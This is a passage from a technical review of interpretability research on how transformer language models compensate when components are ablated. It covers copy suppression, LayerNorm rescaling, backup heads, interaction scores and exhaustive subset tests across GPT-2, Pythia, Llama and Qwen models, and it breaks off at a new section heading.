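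In their main experiment, Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation on each head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. For many heads, the correct token's logit fell by less than the head's direct effect, even in the last layer, where no later attention or MLP layer could have compensated. They also found self-repair in other sizes of Pythia and in GPT-2 and Llama models, particularly among heads in later layers. Most heads do little on most tokens, so the comparison across models used only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest.

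The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a head that had supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For some heads, such as 20.14 in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token had no clear relationship to the effect of ablation. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

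Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is less of a problem for circuit research than it might seem. Researchers usually need to know only whether a component is important, and a few components are far more important than the rest, so even considerably underestimating their importance may not change which ones researchers select. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but circuit studies mostly use narrow tasks, where repair can be nearly complete. In the IOI task, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, and Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be lossless in such settings.

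### Suppression that stops

Part of this repair occurs because a later component stops suppressing the answer. In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the first "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When they deleted everything the head does except this copy suppression, the remaining behaviour accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

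In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads respond by suppressing that prediction, so there is less to suppress without it. When McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences about three unrelated people, the negative heads attended almost equally to the two names.

To measure how much the two negative heads contribute to self-repair, researchers ablated the name movers and recorded how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The negative heads supplied 39% of the total increase.

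MLP neurons can do the same thing, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net gain of 0.3. If a researcher ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair.

The term "repair" is somewhat misleading here because the intact model was already cancelling that 0.7. No component has replaced the head, and 0.3 accurately measures how much the answer depended on it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) extends this argument by attributing apparent self-repair to counteracting effects that were present before the ablation.

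A few neurons often provide much of the anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of the last MLP layer's 11,008 neurons compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. The neurons that help vary with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer change by small amounts that largely cancel out, so the few most helpful neurons account for only part of the change in the MLPs.

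Copy suppression itself can also have a real backup. Once head 10.7 has suppressed a token, head 11.10 is less likely to suppress it again. If head 10.7 is ablated, head 11.10 often suppresses the token instead.

### Rescaling by the final LayerNorm

LayerNorm causes another part of self-repair, without any head or neuron changing its output. Before a transformer converts the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides it by a scaling factor proportional to the vector's length. (Some models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which has the same effect here.) The output of a head that supports the correct token often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The scaling factor then falls, and dividing by a smaller number makes the other components' contributions to the logits larger.

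If nothing else changes, the correct token's logit changes by

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale therefore produces 0.19 of self-repair.

The final LayerNorm explains why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in the last layer of the Pythia models. The attention heads and the MLP in each layer of these models work in parallel, so nothing else can respond to the loss of a last-layer head. When they ablated one such head in Pythia-160M, the LayerNorm scaling factor fell on about 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. The size of this change also depends on the value that replaces the head's output.

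Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they regard this as a rough indication. The ratio of repair to direct effect can take extreme values on individual tokens, so they limited it to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They note that the result could partly reflect LayerNorm repair exceeding the direct effect in 30% of cases. The 30% estimate is a share of the direct effect, while McDougall and colleagues' 39% is a share of the total repair, so the two figures can't be added together.

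### Heads that start copying

In the remaining mechanism, another head does the missing head's job, as the word "backup" suggests. McDougall and colleagues combined the weights of the name movers and the backup heads to examine how the name movers control the backups. For 141 names, they calculated whether a later head would attend to a name more or less after a name mover had copied it. Negative heads attend more to the copied name, and backup heads attend less. Ablating the name movers therefore lets the backup heads attend more to the name, and since they copy what they attend to, they add it to the output. In the toy backup network, A's activity keeps B off in the same way.

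McDougall and colleagues didn't identify the signal that the backups respond to. Removing the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the name's logit had little effect on most of the backup heads, so the signal must lie mainly in some other direction.

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup heads sometimes copy names during normal runs on more varied text. They also got the backups to copy names on the IOI task by giving them the residual stream from the point where the name movers read it. So these heads are backups on one narrow task, but may be part of the main mechanism on other inputs.

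### How the sources of repair change with model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair on the IOI task into parts that sum exactly to the total. They ablate retrieval heads, a broader class that includes heads like the name movers. Their equation is

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose and H is the fall in the logit difference that remains at the output. The other terms are the repair. R is the reduction in copy suppression, B is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalisation.

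Ablating the ten strongest retrieval heads in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, produced a total repair of 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. Reduced suppression therefore accounts for about a third of the repair, close to the 39% that McDougall and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Its contribution can't grow much as more heads are removed, because the suppressors lowered the answer's logit by only 0.41 before ablation. With twenty or more heads ablated, the other components contributed at least twice as much as reduced suppression.

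B includes the contributions of both backup heads and MLP neurons that erase less after the ablation, partly offset by components that get worse. To test whether the responding heads help, Gupta and colleagues held some of them at their normal output so that they couldn't respond to the ablation. They report that these responses helped preserve the answer in models of every size they tested.

They then compared six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Ten heads contribute different amounts in different models, so they compared the models at the same loss of direct contribution, 0.5 logits. They estimated the results at that loss by interpolating between experiments. The table shows the smallest and largest models. The third row comes from a separate experiment with a loss of about 0.8 logits.

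| Measurement | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression in the normal run, as a share of the logit difference | about 25% | about 5% |
| Share of the lost contribution left after suppression falls | about 27% | nearly 90% |
| Share of that remainder restored by other attention heads | about 80% | about 9% |
| Fall in the logit difference after a loss of 0.5 logits | none (a rise of about 0.05) | about 0.38 |

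The smallest model slightly overcompensated, while the largest restored only about a quarter of the loss. The OPT family of open models showed the same trend. Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models need less suppression because they form the answer more precisely. In the four smaller Pythia models, the logit difference rises above its final value in the middle layers and then falls, but in the two largest it peaks at the output.

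Self-repair also occurs when the damage is less drastic than ablation. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately poor method to round the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit integers. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

These results suggest that the earlier findings, most of which come from small models, may overstate how much repair to expect in larger ones. But McGrath and colleagues' 70% figure comes from a 7-billion-parameter model, so the task and the choice of what to remove probably matter too. Even the largest Pythia model, released in 2023, is much smaller than today's leading systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the decline continues at their size.

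A model can show less self-repair without having less redundancy. An active duplicate that adds the same amount before and after the ablation doesn't affect R or B, so a larger model could have more duplicates than a smaller one and still show less self-repair.

### Why training would produce self-repair

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 learned to compensate for missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations throughout the model during training. Dropout favors spreading a job over several components. Without it, learning to compensate would seem wasteful, since no head is missing in normal use.

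McGrath and colleagues say their results disprove this explanation, because their model showed the Hydra effect despite being trained without dropout. The Pythia models, also trained without dropout, repair themselves too. These results show that dropout isn't necessary for repair, but it could still make repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2, which fits that possibility. But GPT-2 also uses one matrix to represent tokens at both the input and the output, while Pythia uses two, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

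As an alternative, McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes damage components by accident. A model that could tolerate such damage would have an advantage during training, even if the ability was useless afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and present it as a conjecture, and they offer no direct evidence for it.

Some evidence suggests that further training can increase self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* measured repair of head 9.9 while fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The repair grew roughly in proportion to training time until an abrupt shift. But the study measured repair in logits, and fine-tuning can also strengthen the circuit itself. If head 9.9's direct effect grew, the amount of repair could have grown with it even if the share of the effect that was repaired stayed the same.

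Much of self-repair may not need an explanation of this kind, because it is a by-product. LayerNorm rescaling follows from the network's arithmetic. Suppression only has to be useful when no component has been removed, and McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why it might be. Negative heads could reduce overconfidence, correct earlier heads that copy words too readily, or cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which comes from using the same matrix for input and output.

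The first theory has some support, since removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident. The third can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia has suppression heads without sharing the matrix. Gupta and colleagues followed four Pythia models through training and found that suppression broadly rose and fell with how far the middle layers overshot the final answer. This fits the idea of correction, but they didn't test whether one causes the other.

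Correction between layers also seems to be common outside the IOI task. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between their contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposed. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

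If so, weakening a layer would also weaken the correction that follows it, and this would appear as self-repair in an ablation study. Patrawala and colleagues found that the pattern was absent early in training and developed during pretraining, so it isn't built into the architecture. It was also absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models, which they suggest may be because both use dropout. This kind of correction therefore can't explain the IOI results in GPT-2, and they didn't measure how much self-repair it produces in the other models.

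By-products of this kind account for suppression and rescaling, but not for heads that start copying a name. For these, Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, under which the residual stream holds a rough guess at the final output and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. When several heads can do the same task, such as copying a name, the first to do it also adds a signal that the task is done, and later heads stay inactive. If that head is removed, the task is not done and the signal is missing, so a later head does it. No part of the network has to detect damage, and the model doesn't need to have encountered any during training.

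This account fits both the way name movers make backup heads attend less to a copied name and what Rushing and Nanda call self-repressing heads. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium back into the head's own input and reran the model, the head's direct effect fell, and it fell further as they added more of the output. Other heads became more active instead, so self-repression isn't universal.

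Some evidence also counts against iterative inference as a general account. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that induction heads, and the previous-token heads they depend on, don't seem to be repaired. The model may have dedicated heads for this work because it is so basic. Other jobs take several heads working in sequence, and repeating them in later layers would require several more. Induction heads may still have duplicates, such as those that Chen and colleagues found feeding the same OR gate. A measure of self-repair would not detect duplicates that were already active in the normal run.

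## Measuring redundancy by removing components together

Active duplicates show up when a researcher removes them together. If two heads copy the same name, removing either one may cost little while removing both costs a lot. Researchers measure this with the interaction of two components i and j:

I(i,j) = Δ({i,j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

Here Δ is the drop in performance when a researcher removes the listed components from the intact model. If i and j contribute independently, the drop from removing both equals the sum of the separate drops, so I is 0. The table shows this calculation for several toy networks.

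| Network | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate network, A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup network, A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER gate, A and B each supply 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND gate, A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Suppressor network (Y = 1 if A + B − N ≥ 1), A and N | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

A positive I is consistent with two components that compensate for each other, whether both were active or one was dormant. A negative I usually means that the two removals cause overlapping damage. At an AND gate, for example, removing A already breaks the output, so removing B as well does no further damage. I is also negative when one removal undoes the harm of the other, as when removing the suppressor N makes up for the loss of A.

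The scale used to measure losses can also make I positive. In the earlier logistic example, A and B each add 6 to the sum that sets the output. Measured on the sum, the losses from removing A, B and both are 6, 6 and 12, so I is 0. Measured on the output, they are about 0.047, 0.047 and 0.952, so I is about 0.86. KL divergence has a milder version of this problem. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two independent components push the logits the same way and removing either one gives a KL divergence of 0.01, removing both gives about 0.04.

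### Opposite names for the same sign

The terms for these results differ between papers. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) calls components redundant when their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, which makes I negative. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair redundant when I is positive and synergistic when it is negative.

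Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells, by removing learned features from the same biological pathway and measuring the effect on features in later layers. Removing two features together typically had 74% of the summed effect of removing each alone, and removing three had 59%. The joint effect of three features was larger than the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements.

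Kendiukhov concludes that each feature independently captures enough of its pathway's contribution. If so, removing one feature should do little damage and removing all of them much more, making I positive. The study almost never found this. The "massive redundancy" it reports is overlapping damage, which is a real property of the model but not evidence that the features can replace each other.

### The cost of testing every combination

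Testing all 10,296 pairs of GPT-2 small's attention heads on 100 prompts each would take about a million runs, which is feasible for a model of this size. But testing the 487,344 triples would take about 49 million runs. The model's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 679 million pairs.

Testing only pairs can miss redundancy among three or more components. If three components are duplicates, removing any two leaves the third working, so I is 0 for every pair. A three-way interaction detects this redundancy. It equals the loss from removing all three components, minus the sum of the losses from removing each pair, plus the sum of the losses from removing each component alone, which here gives 1 − 0 + 0 = 1. Checking every set of four attention heads in GPT-2 small would require about 17 million more tests.

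Researchers can avoid choosing an order of interaction by testing every subset of a small group of components. Ten components have 1,024 subsets, but the 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 MLP neurons. A demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire prompted the study. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, an open language model, the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. The group clearly mattered, but the demonstration didn't test whether the model needed all 18 neurons or whether removing other neurons could have had the same effect.

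Yavuz used smaller models and two-step riddles, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 of these riddles. For each model, Yavuz kept the 10 or 11 that the model answered correctly by a clear margin and whose two steps it also answered correctly when asked separately. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the intermediate one, here "Scar" minus "Simba".

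For each riddle, Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations at the last token with their values from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" The answer flips if the margin falls below zero. The table gives the results for the selected groups.

| Result | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riddles flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
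| Riddles flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Smallest flipping subset, for each flipped riddle | 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, Lion King riddle | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Flipped riddles with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Pairs of neurons with a clear interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

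A flip rarely required all 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 flipped riddles, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could cause the flip, so an explanation that named only one would have been incomplete. Yavuz identified these subsets by the margin alone and didn't check what the models then wrote.

Disjoint subsets don't have to be duplicates, however. Suppose the margin is 3 and replacing any one of the 12 neurons lowers it by 0.6, with no interactions. Replacing any six neurons then lowers the margin by 3.6 and flips the answer, and so does replacing the other six. This happens because replacing all 12 would lower the margin by 7.2, more than twice the amount needed to flip the answer, and not because any neuron compensates for the loss of another.

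The measurements look more like this additive case than an OR gate. The sum of the neurons' separate effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation among subsets. On average, a subset's effect was about 80% of that sum, so the typical interaction was slightly negative. If the neurons had been redundant in producing "Scar", replacing some of them would have had little effect until the last one was replaced.

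Simple addition would also explain a link that Yavuz found between disjoint subsets and the model's confidence. If the margin in the example were raised to 4, a flip would take seven neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two disjoint sets of seven. Among the real riddles, 13 of the 15 with a margin below 4 had disjoint flipping subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cutoff of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results and because the riddles with large margins may differ in other ways.

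The replacement raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered the logit of the right answer by 3.7. Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step riddle also removed about 85% to 92% of the margin in the typical case. Part of the effect was therefore disruption, and the neurons may not specifically encode the intermediate answer.

### A group that passed the usual control

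In a separate study, Yavuz showed that a subset analysis can succeed on a group that has little to do with the question. Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, choosing between two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of zeroing them. Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it.

The effects of the group's neurons were almost perfectly additive, and no pair interacted. For eight of the ten questions, two disjoint subsets each had at least half of the full group's effect. The same neurons also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

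But replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital-city questions barely changed the margin. These activations were nearly constant, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of about 2.5. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers relied on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carried information about the particular question. If Yavuz had used only zero ablation, the disjoint subsets would have looked like alternative sources of the answer "Paris". Yavuz therefore recommends both testing random neurons and replacing a group's activations with values from other inputs.

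Both studies are small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and one random group per question. The riddle experiments also used low-precision arithmetic with errors of up to 0.5 logits, which could hide weak interactions.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

Clear evidence that neurons compensate for one another comes from a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of neurons that the model uses together, without choosing a behaviour in advance. They ran the model on ten million prompts and scored each neuron by its activation times the slope of the model's top prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked those that appeared together more often than chance, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into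 communities.

They then tested each community on new prompts, measuring the KL divergence from the model's normal predictions. A community had to pass three tests, which the researchers could apply to all or some of the layers it occupied:

- Removing the community must cause a divergence of at least 0.7 (necessity).
- Removing the other MLP neurons in those layers must cause a divergence of at most 0.2 (sufficiency).
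- Removing the community and the other MLP neurons together must cause a divergence of at least 0.7, since otherwise any community would look sufficient.

In the last two tests, the researchers kept a few "always on" neurons that rank highly on more than a fifth of all prompts. They also left attention heads and the MLP neurons in other layers intact, so sufficiency here applies only to particular layers. At least one community passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for communities with shuffled members.

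One community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", removing the six caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, reduced the median divergence to 0.053. When only the always-on neurons were kept, it was 3.15. This is lower than when the six alone were removed, which suggests that some of the other neurons promote wrong words when the six are missing.

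To see what the six neurons contribute separately and together, Shilov and colleagues removed every subset of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. Except for the always-on neurons, they kept the other MLP neurons in the six layers switched off. The table shows some of the 64 results, with each neuron labelled by its layer and number.

| Community neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
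|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| All except L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| All except L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Neuron L14:11888 performs most of the community's function when it is the only neuron left, yet removing it from the full community changes almost nothing. Removing either it or L5:3846 alone increases the KL divergence by at most 0.01, while removing both increases it by 0.59. The joint increase therefore exceeds the sum of the separate increases by between 0.57 and 0.59, which is the value of I. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, but this is unlikely to explain the result, because it would turn two losses of 0.01 into a joint loss of only about 0.04.

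A search for the smallest sufficient set would return L14:11888 and L5:3846, which together perform as well as all six neurons. It would leave out the other four, which can perform much of the same function. Removing the neurons one at a time would do worse, since none of the six would appear necessary.

Shilov and colleagues call this pattern redundant voting, meaning that each neuron contributes separately and unequally to the same outcome. This implies that the neurons are active duplicates, not dormant backups. Their method for finding the community supports that reading, because a neuron with an activation of 0 on a prompt scores 0 and can't enter the ranking based on that prompt. But the subset results come from a model with most of six MLP layers removed. In the intact model, other neurons might provide more redundancy or interfere.

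However, in a community that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron, L23:6134, raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### Dividing an IOI head's effect into three parts

Aghilar and colleagues applied the exhaustive approach to attention heads. They chose ten heads from the IOI circuit to cover its main roles, mean-ablated all 1,024 subsets, and recorded the logit difference for each. They did this with five samples of prompts.

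Their summary for each head depends on its gain, which is how much the logit difference rises when they restore that head while keeping some set C of the other nine. They compute the gain for every possible C and define:

- U, the unique part, is the smallest gain in any context.
- R, the redundant part, is the gain when C is empty, minus U.
- S, the synergistic part, is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when C is empty.

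The three parts add up to the largest gain. In the duplicate network, restoring A gains 1 without B and 0 with B, so U = 0, R = 1 and S = 0. At an AND gate, restoring A gains 0 without B and 1 with B, so U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1.

Aghilar and colleagues designed these profiles because a single interaction score can hide how components work together. Their example is the XOR of three random bits, where knowing any two bits gives no information about the output without the third. Some standard scores are therefore 0 for every pair. Others are 1/4 or −1/4 for each pair, although the whole effect depends on all three bits. The profile instead gives each bit a synergistic part of 1/2.

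The profile can hide redundancy, though. In the earlier example, a behaviour needs component C and at least one of A and B. Restoring A by itself gains 0 because C is missing. Restoring A gains 1 when only C is present and 0 when B and C are both present, so A has U = 0, R = 0 and S = 1. B and C have the same profile as A, even though A and B can replace each other and nothing can replace C.

This matters for the IOI circuit, where name movers and their backups depend on earlier heads for information about which name to copy. Aghilar et al. extended the analysis to 26 heads, including four that both they and Wang et al. identify as backup name movers. R was only 0.02 to 0.19 for these four. The two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, had the largest values, 3.07 and 2.70.

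R can also be large because restoring a component does harm in some contexts. In the ten-head analysis, restoring name mover 9.6 alone raised the logit difference by 0.15, but restoring it in the worst context lowered the logit difference by 1.21, so R = 1.37. If another head had simply been doing the same job, the worst gain would have been 0 and R would have been at most 0.15.

The same qualification applies to the paper's main finding, that heads such as 10.0 score very low under activation patching but have large synergistic parts. This patching restores one head while the other nine are ablated. A name mover can't do much without the other heads, so its low score shows that it depends on them. Wang and colleagues found 10.0 easily by altering heads in the intact model.

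Scores for pairs are more informative. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues compute the interaction in every context and record its largest positive and largest negative values. In the example with A, B and C, this correctly classifies A and B as redundant with each other and each of them as synergistic with C. The table gives averages for some of the ten-head results, converted to the sign convention used for I.

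| Pair of roles in the IOI circuit | Largest positive I (cover) | Largest negative I (shared damage), without its sign |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token head and induction head | 0.226 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.165 | 0.272 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.039 | 0.200 |
| Induction head and S-inhibition head | 0.003 | 0.383 |

The duplicate-token head and the induction head both help detect that a name has appeared twice, so it makes sense that one can compensate for the loss of the other. An S-inhibition head uses that information, so removing either the S-inhibition head or the induction head disrupts the same sequence of computations.

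The paper describes pairs of heads with the same role as mainly redundant, but in these averages shared damage is larger than cover for both name movers and S-inhibition heads. In the 26-head analysis, cover is slightly larger for both. Which of the two is larger therefore depends on which other heads the researcher includes.

### Removing five heads or their whole community

The choice of group can reverse the sign of I. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Richard Wang, 2026) grouped GPT-2 small's heads without running the model on any text. For every pair of heads, it measured how closely the earlier head's write directions match the later head's read directions. A clustering algorithm then divided the strongly linked heads into five communities.

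One community of 30 heads contained all five heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their attention patterns. To measure induction, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The intact model's average loss fell from 12.61 nats on the first 128 tokens to 0.21 on the copy, a gain of 12.40. The table shows how much of that gain disappeared when Wang replaced different heads' outputs with their averages.

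| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of the copying gain destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token | 1 | 1.9% |
| The rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| Head 4.11 and the rest | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Removing random groups of 30 heads from the same layers destroyed at most 4.9% of copying, so the community is clearly important for copying. Wang notes that removing the whole community destroys more than the 76.2% total from removing its three parts separately, and attributes this to redundancy.

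The three-way sum hides two interactions with opposite signs. Between head 4.11 and the other 24 heads, I is 72.9 − 1.9 − 13.5 = +57.5 points, so those heads appear to compensate almost completely for the loss of head 4.11. Between the five induction heads and the other 25, I is 94.7 − 60.8 − 72.9 = −39 points. Induction heads need information from previous-token heads, so removing either group damages the same process. The interaction is also negative because the two separate losses add up to 133.7%, and an ablation can't destroy much more than 100%.

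Wang describes the community's other 24 members as almost inactive individually, but the reported decomposition removes only head 4.11 by itself and removes the other 24 as a group. Removing that group destroyed 13.5%, which is hard to distinguish from chance, since removing one of the five matched random groups destroyed 36.1%.

The comparison gave different results in other models. The induction heads in the table are the ones from the top five that fall inside the community, and the last column is calculated from the other three columns.

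| Model | Heads in community | Induction heads removed | Rest of community removed | Whole community removed | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | −39.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | +13.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 | 1.0% | 102.0% | 108.5% | +5.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 | 18.5% | 92.1% | 86.2% | −24.4 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 35.7% | 96.9% | 97.1% | −35.5 |

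In GPT-2 Medium, removing the five strongest induction heads hardly affects copying, but removing them after the rest of the community lowers copying by another 18 points. Something in the rest of the community therefore compensates for their loss. This qualifies Rushing and Nanda's informal impression that induction heads don't seem to be repaired, although we can't tell from removal alone whether the compensation comes from self-repair or from duplicates that were already active.

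The results for the largest communities are harder to interpret because removing random groups of the same size also reduced the gain, by over 20% in GPT-2 Large and by up to 97% in GPT-Neo-125M. Wang treats the GPT-Neo-125M result as a caveat.

### What cheaper searches give up

Nobody can test every subset of a whole model's components, so researchers need shortcuts, which often miss redundancy. One shortcut is a greedy search, which builds up a set of components to remove by repeatedly adding the one whose removal does the most further damage. Choosing three of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 144 + 143 + 142 = 429 tests, while testing every set of three would take 487,344.

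The weakness of greedy search is its first step. In the "an" community, all six single removals left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, so noise could easily decide where the search began. Single removals also wouldn't show that L14:11888 and L5:3846 matter so much together. Even a reliable first step can lead away from the best set. Shilov and colleagues saw this when choosing settings for their clustering algorithm. The best single setting, 256, covered 5.74% of prompts, but the best pair, 128 and 512, covered 8.13%. A greedy search would have started with 256 and never found that pair.

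Shapley values avoid the problem of the first step by averaging each component's effect over random orders of removal. If a component is one of ten duplicates, its true score is 0.1, and 100 random orders would estimate it with a standard error of 0.03. Removing 144 heads one by one in 100 orders takes 14,400 tests, more than the 10,296 needed to test every pair once.

Sampled Shapley values also don't show which components can replace each other. Suppose A and B are duplicates that can each supply half of a behaviour, and C and D are duplicates that can each supply the other half. All four get a Shapley value of 1/4. Four independent components that each supply a quarter would get the same values, although none of them is redundant. Pairwise interactions distinguish the two cases, since I(A,B) is 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second.

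Sampling subsets introduces its own bias in the method of Aghilar and colleagues. U is the smallest gain in any context, so U is too high if the sample misses the context with the smallest gain, which may be the one where a duplicate is present. They point out that sampled results therefore overstate how unique a component is. Since R is the gain from restoring the head alone minus U, the same sample makes R too low.

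The most serious risk comes from choosing candidates by their individual effects before testing combinations. In the duplicate network, this discards both A and B, and no later search can recover them. Yavuz chose half of each group by measured single-neuron effect and half by a gradient estimate of that effect, and acknowledges that these criteria may miss neurons that matter only in combination. This may be one reason so few of the pairs interacted. In GPT-2 small, the same kind of screen could have discarded head 4.11, because removing it alone eliminated only 1.9% of the copying gain.

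Other ways of choosing candidates have different limitations. Aghilar and colleagues analysed ten heads whose roles earlier work had established, so they couldn't reveal an unknown duplicate outside that list. Shilov and colleagues looked for neurons that were influential on the same prompts, which favours active duplicates over dormant backups. Wang's grouping by weights can put a dormant backup in the same group as the head it replaces, because a backup reads from and writes to the same directions whether or not it is contributing. However, the groups are large, and even the 30-head community in GPT-2 small has over a billion subsets.

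## Searching for a second circuit

Researchers can also look for redundancy one circuit at a time. They find a circuit that performs a task, then search for another that performs the same task without the first. They can steer the second search away from the first circuit in two ways.

Researchers can search for a second circuit by deleting the first one or by penalising its reuse. In the deletion method, they ablate the first circuit's edges, keep them ablated, and score the remaining edges. They then test larger and larger sets of the top-scoring edges to see whether any set reproduces the behaviour. In the penalty method, all the edges stay available, but the search objective includes a penalty for each edge reused from the first circuit.

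Both procedures find the spare component in each toy network. In the duplicate network, where A and B both copy X, the first search returns the path through A and the next returns the path through B. In the backup network, B turns on when the researcher deletes the path through A or tests the path through B by itself. A second circuit can therefore work perfectly even if B was inactive before the researcher intervened.

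Deletion can also miss a duplicate. Suppose X reaches A and B only through a component M. The first circuit is then the path from X through M and A to Y. Deleting it cuts B off from X, so the new search finds nothing, even though B duplicates A. Penalizing reuse avoids this problem, because the search can still reuse the edge from X to M.

### Deleting the animacy circuit

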